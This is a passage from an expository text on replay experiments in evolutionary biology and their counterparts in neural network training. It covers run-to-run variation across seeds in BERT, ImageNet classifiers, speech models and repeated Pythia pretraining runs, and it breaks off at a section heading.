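Restart replays can also show that an outcome was less inevitable than it seemed. A lineage that could not use citrate survived in the same flask for more than 10,000 generations after citrate use appeared, then disappeared between generations 43,500 and 44,000. Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015), in *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*, suspected that the citrate users had evolved into better competitors and driven it out. If so, the mutations responsible should already have been present in the sample from generation 43,500, because a new mutation needs hundreds of generations to spread, and replays from that sample should have ended in extinction again.

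They ran 20 replays from that sample and 20 from generation 40,000, each for 500 generations, and the lineage survived in all 40. If the chance of extinction from the later sample had been 14%, the lineage would have had only about a 5% chance of surviving all 20 replays. The team then added cells of the lost lineage to populations from after the extinction, and the cells established themselves even at about 0.001% of the mixture. Turner and colleagues concluded that an accidental laboratory disturbance had probably killed the lineage. The original record contained no sign of such an accident, and competition had seemed a reasonable explanation until the replays contradicted it.

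### Separating adaptation, chance and history

Michael Travisano and colleagues ran the first historical-difference experiment that measured how much the past mattered. In 1995 they reported taking one strain from each of Lenski's twelve populations after 2,000 generations on glucose. They started three new populations from each strain and grew all 36 for 1,000 generations on a different sugar, maltose. This arrangement let them divide the results into three parts:

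- Adaptation is the change in the overall average between the start and the end.
- Chance is the variation among populations that came from the same strain.
- History is the variation among the averages of different strains, beyond what chance alone would produce.

A smaller example with invented fitness values shows how the division works.

| Founding strain | Fitness at start | Copy 1 at end | Copy 2 at end | Average at end |
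|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 1.18 | 1.22 | 1.20 |
| B | 0.90 | 1.20 | 1.24 | 1.22 |
| C | 1.10 | 1.22 | 1.26 | 1.24 |

Average fitness rises from 0.90 to 1.22, so adaptation contributes 0.32. The variance among strains falls from 0.04 at the start to 0.0004 in their final averages. Chance alone could account for what remains, because the two copies of each strain have a variance of 0.0008, which gives averages of two copies a variance of 0.0008 / 2 = 0.0004. The estimate for history at the end is therefore 0.0004 − 0.0004 = 0. With only one copy of each strain, a researcher could not have made this subtraction and might have attributed the differences to history.

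Travisano and colleagues found much the same for fitness. The strains differed greatly in fitness when first grown on maltose, but their descendants had nearly converged after 1,000 generations. Chance and history had more influence on cell size, which is only weakly connected to fitness. Whether history matters can therefore depend on which property the researcher measures.

### Which features repeat

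In their survey, Blount and colleagues found that replicate populations usually resemble one another most in fitness, less in the traits that produce it and least in their mutations. In Lenski's experiment, many of the same genes changed in several populations, but rarely at the same position in the DNA. The populations also differed much more when researchers tested them on foods other than glucose. Blount and colleagues often found that replicates that were equally fit in the environment where they evolved could perform differently elsewhere.

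One reason is that a population can reach the same fitness by several routes. Karkare, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon*, studied 24 populations of *E. coli* that had evolved for 8,000 generations with lactose as a constant or occasional food. A common mutation disables the protein that keeps the lactose-digesting genes switched off. It spread in 16 of the populations but was not detected in the other eight.

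Bad luck was unlikely to explain why eight populations lacked the mutation. In computer simulations, it took over more than 90% of the time, even in populations much smaller than the real ones. Karkare and colleagues then inserted the mutation into strains from those eight populations. It gave no benefit or did harm, reducing their fitness by 7% on average, whereas it still helped in the populations that had acquired it naturally. Earlier mutations had given the eight another way to start growing quickly on lactose. They had reached the same fitness as the rest, so measuring only fitness on lactose would not have revealed the difference.

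The general pattern has exceptions. In *Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories*, Plucain, Suau and colleagues (2016) grew 16 populations on four food sources for 1,000 generations, then moved them all to one new environment for another 1,000. Final fitness and growth rate depended on the earlier food source. For instance, populations that had lived on acetate ended fitter than those that had lived on gluconate, although the two groups had entered the new environment about equally fit. Yet the researchers found no link between the earlier food and the genes that mutated in the second phase. They had only 31 new mutations to analyze, so they could easily have missed a modest link.

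Another experiment shows that strong repetition and frequent contingency can occur together. In 2015 an Israeli group put five populations of *E. coli* into rich broth and never fed them again, so the survivors have lived on the remains of dead cells. Zion, Katz and Hershberg (2024), in *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism*, sequenced 637 samples from the first six years. Excluding lineages with unusually high mutation rates, about 88.5% of mutations fell in places that had mutated in at least two populations, and those places made up only 5.7% of the genome.

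Even so, about a third of the places that mutated repeatedly showed a statistical link with at least one other. Bacteria with a mutation in one place were more likely to have one in the other, and in most of the strongest pairs the same one always came first. Zion and colleagues call these contingencies putative, since a statistical link does not prove that one mutation enabled the other. But the study shows why evolution can depend on the past and still be predictable. If nearly every population acquires the first mutation, the mutation that depends on it will be common too.

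The effect of history also depends on how far back it lies. Blount and colleagues conclude that populations converge less fully the longer they have been apart and the more their earlier environments differed. Smith, Smith and colleagues found in *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history* that distant ancestry and recent adaptation both affected fitness, but that only recent history produced predictable patterns.

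### Potentiation

Restart replays directly measure how likely an outcome had become at each moment. The potentiation of an outcome at a given moment is the share of replays from that moment that produce it. If 40 of 100 replays from generation 50 produce the outcome, its potentiation at generation 50 is 40%. Biologists call an event that raises this share a potentiating event. The actualizing event is the one that finally produces the outcome, such as the DNA duplication in the citrate case.

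Replaying bacterial evolution is too slow to measure potentiation at every generation, but computer programs can evolve much faster. In *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*, Ferguson and Lalejini (2026) evolved populations of 500 small programs that had to classify numbers as small, large or neither. Each generation, the software selected parents by their performance on 100 test cases and copied them with random changes. Only 3 of 1,000 populations found a perfect solution within 200 generations. Ferguson and Lalejini reran those three from their original random seeds, which reproduced them exactly, and saved the full population at every generation. They then ran 100 replays from each saved generation, nearly 37,000 in all.

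In one population, potentiation jumped from 5% to 62% at generation 93, although a perfect solution did not appear until generation 120. With 100 replays, the margin of error at 62% is about ten points, so sampling error cannot explain the jump. The best program's score rose only from 75% to 76% of the test cases in that generation. In another population, potentiation rose from 1% to 40% in one generation while the best score stayed the same. In the third, potentiation fell substantially at times, even though the programs had passed the score at which most other populations got stuck. Changes in score were therefore a poor guide to whether a population was likely to reach a solution.

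Potentiation, the chance of success, equals the average of its possible values in the next generation, weighted by how likely each one is. If the true value just before generation 93 was 5%, the chance that the next generation would raise it to 62% or more was at most 0.05 / 0.62, or about 8%, because otherwise the average would exceed 5%. Large jumps from a low starting value must therefore be uncommon, and across all possible histories the falls balance the rises. Ferguson and Lalejini chose their three populations because they had succeeded, so potentiation had to reach 100% eventually in each. In a random sample of the 1,000 populations, potentiation would mostly have faded to zero.

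A jump shows when a potentiating event happened but not what it was. In the population that jumped at generation 93, the dominant line of descent had acquired two mutations at that point, and either or both could have been responsible. Ferguson and Lalejini recommend further replays from altered populations, some with only one of the mutations and some with only the other. These would test whether the outcome depends causally on a specific change, whereas ordinary restarts test whether it depends on everything that happened between two samples. In the population that jumped without an improvement in its best score, the dominant line had no new mutation at that moment, so the cause may have been a change elsewhere in the population.

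### Matching the designs to training experiments

Each of the three designs has a counterpart in the training of neural networks.

| Biological design | Training experiment | What a difference in outcomes would show |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel replay | Repeat the whole run with new seeds | The recipe leaves the outcome open |
| Restart replay | Resume several times from each of several checkpoints, with new data orders | Within one checkpoint, the outcome was still open; between checkpoints, its probability changed along the way |
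| Historical-difference experiment | Give models with different pretraining the same post-training, several times each | The effect of post-training depends on the earlier phase |

Training runs with different seeds are only loosely comparable to parallel replays. Lenski's populations started from essentially the same genome, whereas a new seed normally changes both the starting weights and the data order. A closer comparison would keep the starting weights the same and change only what happens during training.

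Ferguson and Lalejini recommend saving the complete state of a population in digital evolution, because replays from a partial sample can give biased results. This advice also applies to restarting neural network training, because the weights are only part of a training run's state. Many training methods keep running averages of past gradients and lower the learning rate on a schedule, and a restart that resets either of these is not a replay of the original run. Each restart should also end at the same total number of steps as the original, so that late restarts do not get extra training. Potentiation then has the same meaning as in biology. In the earlier example with shapes and colours, it would be the share of restarts from a checkpoint that end with the shape rule. Researchers have run such restarts on neural networks, mostly to find out when a run's outcome becomes fixed.

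The historical-difference version could be analysed as Travisano and colleagues analysed their experiment. Suppose a developer pretrains four models with different seeds, gives each the same post-training three times, and measures how often the twelve finished models refuse harmful requests. The average change in the refusal rate corresponds to adaptation. Differences among the three copies of one pretrained model correspond to chance, and differences between the four pretrained models beyond what chance explains correspond to history. If history contributed almost nothing, post-training would have erased the differences on that test. The models could still differ on other kinds of request, just as bacteria with equal fitness on one food can differ in fitness on another.

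### Where the match fails

A flask of bacteria contains many millions of competing cells with different mutations, whereas a training run has a single set of weights that follows one path. Some of the explanations in the citrate case therefore have no direct equivalent in training. In the flask, a better glucose user could outcompete a weak citrate user in the next generation, and a rare lineage could survive unnoticed for thousands of generations before taking over. An ordinary training run has no other set of weights that could outcompete the current one or persist alongside it. Parts of one network can compete in a looser sense, as when an early feature leaves little gradient for an alternative, but they don't reproduce at different rates.

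Neural network training involves no reproduction. Mutations arise whether or not they would help, and selection then changes how common they are. Gradient descent instead calculates a helpful change for every weight at each step. Chance affects where a run starts and which examples shape each step, but it does not supply the changes. The long wait for a rare mutation is therefore a poor model for a skill that a network learns late.

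Conditions also vary more during neural network training than in Lenski's experiment. Lenski's broth has stayed the same since 1988, so replays from generation 5,000 and generation 30,000 take place in the same environment. Developers usually reduce the learning rate as training proceeds and may also change the data. If restarts from a late checkpoint all reach the same outcome, the network may have settled on a rule, or the remaining steps may be too small to change the rule it uses. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by restarting from the late checkpoint with a higher learning rate, although this would no longer be a strict replay.

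Nobody can make a second flask of *E. coli* undergo the same mutations in the same order, but a researcher training a neural network can save a set of starting weights and a data order and reuse each as often as needed. The researcher can then run a crossed experiment, for example by pairing each of ten sets of starting weights with each of ten data orders, giving 100 runs. If nearly all runs from one set of starting weights learned the shape rule and nearly all from another learned the colour rule, the starting weights would matter most. If the outcomes instead followed the data order, the data order would matter most. If a data order led to shape from some starting weights and to colour from others, the outcome would depend on the combination, much as the effect of a mutation in *E. coli* depends on earlier mutations.

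## Repeated training tested on unfamiliar data

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned Google's language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* shows how much these runs can differ on unfamiliar data.

### One hundred copies of BERT

Each item in this task pairs a premise with a hypothesis. The model should answer "entailment" if the premise implies the hypothesis, "contradiction" if it rules the hypothesis out, and "neutral" otherwise. The training examples came from MNLI, a large collection in which pairs that share many words tend to be entailments. A model can therefore score well with the shortcut of answering "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise.

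The shortcut fails when word order matters. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although both use the same words. A test set called HANS contains many such pairs, as well as pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer.

All 100 runs started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small output layer. On new MNLI items, accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the items on average. Accuracy varied far more on HANS pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, and it depended on the grammatical construction.

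| Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow | Lowest accuracy | Mean | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| The tourist by the manager saw the artists. | The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. | The athlete saw the judge. | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| The student was stopped by the doctor. | The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

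HANS merges "contradiction" and "neutral" into one answer, so guessing would score 50%. Most models scored lower than that on the first construction because they followed the shortcut. The best models must have made some use of sentence structure rather than just answering "entailment" less often, because all 100 models still scored between 93% and 98% on the word-overlap pairs that really are entailments.

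In the last row, every model failed on passive sentences, so this failure comes from the training recipe, including the pretrained BERT that all the runs shared. Success on the doctor and lawyer example, by contrast, depended on the run. A researcher with only one of these models could not have told which failures came from the recipe and which from the particular run.

McCoy and colleagues conjectured that many sets of weights fit the training data about equally well, so small random differences determine which one a run reaches. They expected even more variation if BERT's pretraining were repeated.

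### Stereotypes and damaged pictures

D'Amour and colleagues soon tested the effect of pretraining in their work on underspecification. They pretrained a larger, 340-million-weight BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times. Accuracy on MNLI again stayed within a point, from 83.4% to 84.4%, while accuracy on HANS varied with both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed.

This design is also a historical-difference experiment. The analysis used a statistic that would be about 1 if the pretraining seed had no effect, and for HANS it was 4.95. With 20 fine-tunings per pretrained model, this implies that pretraining contributed about 0.2 times as much variance as fine-tuning, since (4.95 − 1) / 20 ≈ 0.2. Five pretraining runs give only a rough estimate, but most of the variation on this test seems to have arisen during fine-tuning.

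The same five pretrained models also differed in how much they relied on gender stereotypes. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned each one 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. They then compared how similar each fine-tuned model rated "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking". They repeated this for many professions and correlated the difference between the two ratings with the percentage of women in each profession in the United States. A model that did not rely on this stereotype would have a correlation near zero. The correlations for the 100 models ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, although their ratings of ordinary sentence pairs matched human ratings about equally well (correlations of 0.87 to 0.90). Models that did better on the ordinary task were only slightly more likely to rely on the stereotype, so a developer who tested for stereotypes could have chosen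 a less stereotyped model with little loss of accuracy, but could not have identified one without such a test.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 classifiers on ImageNet. Mean accuracy on ordinary test pictures was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. They also tested the classifiers on pictures damaged in several ways. On heavily pixelated pictures, mean accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times that on ordinary pictures. On brightened pictures, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. How much the runs differ therefore depends on how the new data differ from the training data, as well as on the training recipe.

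### Runs that fall into two groups

Differences between runs can also be nearly all-or-nothing. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) trained networks to detect whether two objects in a picture were identical. They started from networks already trained on captioned pictures, including a vision transformer, a design that can compare any part of a picture with any other. They fine-tuned the transformer five times on random closed squiggles, then tested it on handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs of objects.

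Four of the five runs reached nearly 100% on all three unfamiliar sets, and the fifth did much worse on all three. Runs of a second kind of network, fine-tuned on handwritten characters, also differed. Three scored above 80% on every unfamiliar set, and two scored substantially lower. Poor results on all three sets suggest that a run missed the general relation, since difficulty with colour or photographs alone would have affected only some of the sets. All runs of a given network started from the same weights and differed only in the random grouping and order of the training examples.

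Tartaglini and colleagues reported the median of five runs in their main results. This is common practice, but it hides a single bad run. Five runs are also too few to estimate how often such failures happen, since one failure in five is compatible with a true failure rate from under 1% to over 70%.

The BERT models also divide roughly into two groups, according to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023): those that used syntax with some success and those that treated sentences much like unordered collections of words. Juneja and colleagues found nearly the same division when they grouped the models by whether a path of low loss connected their weights.

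Ordinary data may contain some clues to which group a model belongs to. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, compared each BERT model's internal activity on ordinary MNLI sentences with that of the model that did best on the difficult HANS pairs. Depending on the distance measure used, the difference in activity had an average rank correlation of 0.46 to 0.57 with the gap in HANS accuracy. But the method requires HANS results to identify the best model, and it worked poorly for 100 smaller BERT models tested on reasoning about numbers, where the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.12.

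### The objection from finite test sets

One model can score higher than another on a test set without being better. Picard concluded from scanning 10,000 seeds that a lucky seed could produce an improvement large enough to publish. In 500 longer training runs, accuracy still ranged from 90.14% to 91.41%. Jordan (2023) argued in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* that such differences mostly reflect which pictures happen to be in the test set. A model's true accuracy is its average over every picture that the same source could supply, and a test set is only a sample of those pictures.

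Jordan trained a small classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 points. Jordan then split the 10,000 test pictures into two halves. If some runs were truly better, those that did well on one half should also have done well on the other. But the quarter of runs that scored best on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points, and the single best run on the first half was no better than average on the second.

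The errors on individual pictures behaved almost like separate coin tosses. For example, 36.2% of the runs classified one picture correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If these events were independent, 0.362 · 0.607, or 22.0%, of the runs should have got both right, and 21.8% did. Let εᵢ be the share of runs that get picture i wrong, and n the number of pictures. If all errors are independent across pictures, the variance of the test error between runs is:

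(1/n²) · Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

This formula predicted a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149. Jordan estimated from the small excess that true accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.033 points. About 95% of the variance in test scores therefore came from the finite test set. For 1,000 ImageNet classifiers, the observed standard deviation was 0.118 points and the estimate for true accuracy was 0.034.

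Choosing the seed with the best test score would barely help under these conditions. But this result depends on thorough training. When Jordan stopped after four passes through the data instead of 64, the standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.52 points, nearly all of the observed 0.56.

### The calibration argument

Jordan also explained why equally good runs should disagree at all, using a property that Jiang and colleagues described in 2021. Under this property, class-wise calibration, if we take all the pictures that a given share of runs assign to a class, the same share of those pictures belong to that class.

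Suppose a network sorts pictures into cats and dogs, and consider 100 pictures that 30% of runs call cats. Calibration means that 30 of them are cats and 70 are dogs. The argument then has four steps:

1. An average run misses 70% of the 30 cats, which is 21 errors, and calls 30% of the 70 dogs cats, which is another 21. Its error rate is 42%.
2. Two runs disagree about a picture when one says "cat" and the other says "dog". The probability is 0.3 · 0.7 + 0.7 · 0.3 = 0.42, the same as the error rate.
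3. Whether a run gets a particular picture wrong is like the toss of a biased coin, with variance 0.3 · 0.7 = 0.21. This is half the error rate, and it is the same for cats and dogs.
4. If the tosses for different pictures are independent, the number of errors has variance 100 · 0.21 = 21, and a standard deviation of about 4.6. Runs will often score several points above or below 58%, even though each has the same expected score.

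The same reasoning applies to any other share q. Both the error rate and the disagreement rate are 2q(1 − q), and the variance for each picture is q(1 − q). For a test of n items with two classes, Jordan proved that the average variance of the test error is:

E/(2n) + (1 − 1/n) · V

Here E is the average error rate and V is the variance of the true error rate between runs. With an error rate of 5% and 10,000 test items, the first term alone gives a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points. Jordan made 511 two-class tasks from CIFAR-10, and the first term predicted the variance closely across all of them.

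Calibrated runs that make mistakes must therefore disagree sometimes, because runs that always agreed could be calibrated only if they were always right. This makes disagreement on familiar data weaker evidence that the runs learned different rules.

Calibration holds only approximately for real models. In the BERT experiment the error rate was about 16%, but two models disagreed on only 6.9% of the items, and all 100 models got the same 526 of 9,815 items wrong. Under perfect calibration, the models would not share so many errors, though some of these may be due to faulty labels. The ImageNet classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues trained had an error rate of 24.1% and disagreed on 16.0% of the pictures.

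Calibration also doesn't guarantee that runs are equally good. In the earlier example of networks that sort by shape or colour, imagine that half the runs learn each rule. The test has equal numbers of blue circles and red squares, labelled by shape. Half the runs call each picture A, and half the pictures are A, so calibration holds exactly. The average error rate and the average disagreement rate are both 50%, as the argument predicts, but every run scores either 100% or zero. The formula still holds, but V is now 0.25 and accounts for nearly all the variance.

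The fourth step fails in this case because the choice of rule, a single coin toss, decides the answer to every picture. Jordan's conclusion that runs are equally good therefore depends on measurements showing that their errors are independent, which calibration does not provide.

### Real differences under distribution shift

Independence broke down when Jordan tested the 1,000 ImageNet classifiers on unfamiliar pictures.

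| Test pictures | Estimated standard deviation of true accuracy |
|---|---|
| ImageNet's own test pictures | 0.034 points |
| New photographs collected to match them | 0.071 points |
| Objects in unusual settings (ObjectNet) | 0.179 points |
| A set with many drawings (ImageNet-R) | 0.181 points |
| Sketches only (ImageNet-Sketch) | 0.257 points |

These differences are real but modest. Among 50 runs, the best and worst would typically differ by a little over one point on the sketches. Runs that did well on one unfamiliar set had almost no advantage on most of the others. The main exception was the two sets that both contain many drawings, but one score still explained only 14% of the variance in the other. This suggests that no run was generally more robust than the rest.

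D'Amour and colleagues had reached a similar result by checking whether randomly scattered errors could explain the variation. Such errors could explain it on ImageNet's own test pictures but not on ObjectNet. Small test sets can still be misleading for unfamiliar data or subgroups. In ten models for diagnosing skin conditions, accuracy seemed unstable for two skin types. Sampling noise could easily explain the variation for one (p = 0.29) but was a less likely explanation for the other (p = 0.03).

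In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) found a much larger effect in a recent speech model with about 2 billion weights. They fine-tuned parts of it six times on recorded audiobooks. The word error rate on new audiobook recordings varied by 0.04 points across the six runs. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings from volunteers, it varied by 8.57 points, and the run that did best on audiobooks did worst on this collection.

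They also enlarged one of their test sets, which covered speakers with different accents, from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings. If the differences between runs had come from the finite test set, the larger set should have cut their standard deviation by about half or more. It fell only from 1.273 to 1.219 on their measure of inequality between accents. In a separate test by ethnicity, the error rate for Black speakers, the group the model served worst, varied by 4.68 points across seeds. The usual error bar for a single run, which reflects only the choice of recordings, was 1.76 points wide.

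Runs can also differ greatly in how they respond to tiny changes in familiar inputs. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits. For each picture, they used a program to search for a proof that no change below a set size could alter the network's answer. The networks' accuracy varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. But at one size of change, the program found a proof for 54.3% of the pictures on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points and a gap of 83 points between the best and worst networks.

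The contrast with accuracy arises partly because Le and Cao stopped each run when it reached 99.4% accuracy. The program also had only five minutes per picture, so some networks may have been harder to verify without being less robust. But the small number of test pictures cannot explain the result, because 100 pictures with independent outcomes would produce a standard deviation of at most 5 percentage points. When Le and Cao split the pictures into halves, the networks' results on the halves had correlations of at least 96.6%.

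The evidence was weaker for ten networks trained to detect frost in pictures of Mars. At five of the six sizes tested, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 6.3 points, close to what the finite test set could produce by itself. The correlations between halves ranged from 31.1% to 83.4%, but estimates from ten networks are imprecise.

Some recipes also produce real differences between runs on familiar data. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases, and estimated a standard deviation in true accuracy of 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (Bui, Savova and Wang, 2025) found that the standard deviation of accuracy across five seeds ranged from about 0.3 to 4.3 points, depending on the language task. For image generators, Dufour and colleagues found that retraining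 changed the quality score 3.2 times as much as drawing new images from the same model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that differences between fine-tuning runs were about twice as large as the usual sampling error. Jordan's result for thoroughly trained image classifiers is therefore a poor default assumption for other recipes.

### Why runs differ, and whether larger models differ less

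As in biology, parallel replays measure how much outcomes vary but not why. The BERT experiment varied the output layer and the data order together, so its results cannot separate their effects. Tartaglini and colleagues varied only the data and showed that its order can be enough to change the outcome. Ginjala and colleagues also started every run from identical weights, so the seed controlled only data order and dropout. With dropout turned off, the standard deviation on their main measure was 78% as large. They did not conclude that data order caused all the remaining variation, because hardware nondeterminism could have contributed.

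In some training recipes, there may be no useful answer to which source of randomness makes runs differ. Jordan multiplied one starting weight by 1.001 and kept the seed the same. After 128 passes through the data, the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 5.14% of the test pictures, compared with 5.19% for networks with different seeds. Training had amplified a negligible change into almost as much variation as changing the seed produced. This explains why the finished networks differ, but not why one BERT run uses word order while another ignores it.

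Evidence is mixed on whether larger models and more training data reduce the variation between runs. D'Amour and colleagues repeated their vision experiment with a larger classifier pretrained on 300 million pictures. The standard deviation between runs was lower than the smaller classifier's on pixelated pictures (0.8 points, against 2.4) but higher on pictures with altered contrast (1.9, against 0.8). The larger classifiers also all shared one pretrained starting point, so size was not the only difference.

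In the speech experiments, moving from 2 billion to 8 billion weights reduced the range on Common Voice from 8.57 to 2.66 points. Part of this reduction arose because the larger model had only three runs instead of six, and fewer runs usually produce a narrower range. More varied training data also seemed to reduce the seed's effect. In 23 of 30 comparisons at 460 hours of speech, the seed affected measures of inequality between groups more than a change in audio compression did. At 960 hours, with more varied recordings, this was true in only 6. But variation between seeds increased when Ginjala and colleagues went from 100 to 460 hours of similar recordings, and again when they trained for three passes instead of one. These results give no simple rule for predicting the spread in a larger model, and they leave out any variation from pretraining.

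## Repeated pretraining of language models

Most of the language models described so far shared a pretrained starting point, so their differences arose only during fine-tuning. Repeating the pretraining could add variation, but there is reason to expect less variation as models and datasets grow. A language model learns to estimate the probability of every possible next word, and any two models that estimated these probabilities perfectly would make identical predictions.

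Few groups have pretrained the same language model more than once with different seeds, because pretraining is expensive. *Pythia* (2023) introduced a family of language models built for studying training, with one run of each model. The developers decided against repeated runs because 25 seeds would have cost about $10 million in computing.

### Repeated runs from BERT to 7 billion weights

In *The MultiBERTs* (2021), Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues pretrained BERT 25 times with different starting weights and data orders. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's AI chips. The researchers wanted to separate claims about one finished model, which they called an artifact, from claims about the procedure that made it. Thousands of papers had reported on BERT, mostly using the few public copies, so it was unclear which of their findings would hold for another copy.

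The original BERT scored within the range of the 25 new models on most tasks, but it beat all of them at recognizing duplicate questions and did worse than them at reading comprehension. Small changes in the training setup may partly explain these differences.

Sellam and colleagues also proposed the Multi-Bootstrap, a method for calculating the uncertainty of a claim about the procedure. It draws 25 models at random from the 25, allowing repeats, draws test items in the same way, and computes the average score. Repeating this many times gives a spread of averages that reflects the choice of both seeds and test items.

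Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, repeated the training of the five smallest Pythia models, which have between 14 million and 410 million weights. They trained each size with nine new seeds, adding 45 runs to the original five. Each run processed about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in 143,000 steps. The runs were mostly consistent. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests improved at similar times, larger models did better on tasks that were not too hard for all of them, and the linguistic information in the models' internal activity developed in similar ways.

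Individual answers were less consistent. The team measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If four answers were equally common, a kappa of 0.5 would mean that two models chose the same answer 62.5% of the time. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the models began by picking the same wrong answers, which would explain the early peak.

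Two of the 50 runs were outliers, with accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. They were also the only runs with sudden spikes in their training loss, so ordinary variation probably doesn't fully explain them. Both were at the largest size, 410 million weights. Two runs picked at random from the 50 would be the same size 18% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that larger models are less stable.

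In the two runs, statistics of the weights, such as their overall size and variance, departed from the usual pattern long before the scores fell. These statistics were of little use as a warning, because reliably predicting the final score required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten much larger models. Each had 7 billion weights and was trained on 210 billion tokens. Only the starting weights differed, and the data came in the same order for all ten. The table shows some of their final scores. The last column is calculated with the earlier coin-toss formula for equally good runs, assuming every question is equally difficult.

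| Test | Questions | Mean score | Standard deviation across seeds | Coin-toss figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing the likely continuation) | 10,042 | 70.1% | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1,165 | 39.7% | 0.87 | 1.43 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8% | 2.04 | 4.09 |
| HumanEval (writing programs) | 164 | 11.9% | 1.75 | 2.53 |
| MMLU (exam questions, answered by letter) | 14,042 | 25.9% | 0.49 | 0.37 |

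The widest spreads come from the smallest tests, and two points on COPA is only two questions. All but one of the spreads are below the coin-toss figure, so these scores give little reason to think some runs were better than others. The coin-toss figure is a generous allowance for noise, because real questions differ in difficulty, and the runs tend to get the easiest ones right and the hardest ones wrong. The exception is MMLU, where the spread is slightly above the coin-toss figure, but ten runs are too few to be sure the excess is real.

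MMLU has four options per question, so these models were close to guessing. When Madaan and colleagues trained a single model with 13 billion weights for longer, its MMLU score jumped at around 800 billion tokens. The ten repeated runs had stopped at about a quarter of that, so they cannot show whether models trained from different seeds would have made the jump at the same time, or at all.

### How predictions diverge and converge during training

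Multiple-choice answers are a coarse comparison, because they record only which option a model ranks highest. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full set of probabilities. In a context c, such as "The cat sat on the", each model gives a probability to every possible next token w. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the probabilities of model q are from those of model p:

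D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(w | c) · log [p(w | c) / q(w | c)]

The sum covers every token in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero if the two models give identical probabilities, and large if q gives a very low probability to tokens that are likely under p. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged the divergence over pairs of seeds and over 4,662 positions in held-out text, using five Pythia seeds at each of the five sizes. They found four phases.

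| Training steps | Divergence between seeds | What the models predict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Hardly changes | All tokens are about equally likely |
| 16 to 256 | Falls sharply | Each token is as likely as it is common, whatever the context |
| 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply | Context begins to matter, in different ways for different seeds |
| 2,000 onwards | Falls slowly, except in the smallest models | Predictions make more use of distant context |

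The models' average loss fell throughout, including in the third phase, when they were becoming less alike. This can happen when models improve in different contexts. In a simple example, there are two contexts, each with two possible next words, and two models start by giving every word a probability of 0.5. Model A then learns to give the right word 0.9 in the first context but makes no progress in the second. Model B does the reverse. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right word, so each model's average loss falls from 0.69 to 0.40, while the average divergence between the models rises from zero to 0.44.

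In the fourth phase, larger models converged again faster. The smallest models hardly converged and ended training about as far apart as they had started. This is some of the best direct evidence that variation shrinks with model size, although the largest of these models had only 410 million weights.

The remaining differences between models trained from different seeds were smallest on common tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of", and larger on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, the models ended further apart than they had begun. The comparison with untrained models is imperfect, because those are close together only in the sense that none of them has learned anything, but it still suggests that the seed matters most where the training data provide the fewest examples.

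The first two phases may partly reflect the training schedule, which raises the learning rate gradually at the start. The later phases are less likely to be specific to Pythia, since Fehlauer and colleagues saw the same sharp divergence and slow return in the MultiBERTs.

### Runs that either succeed or fail

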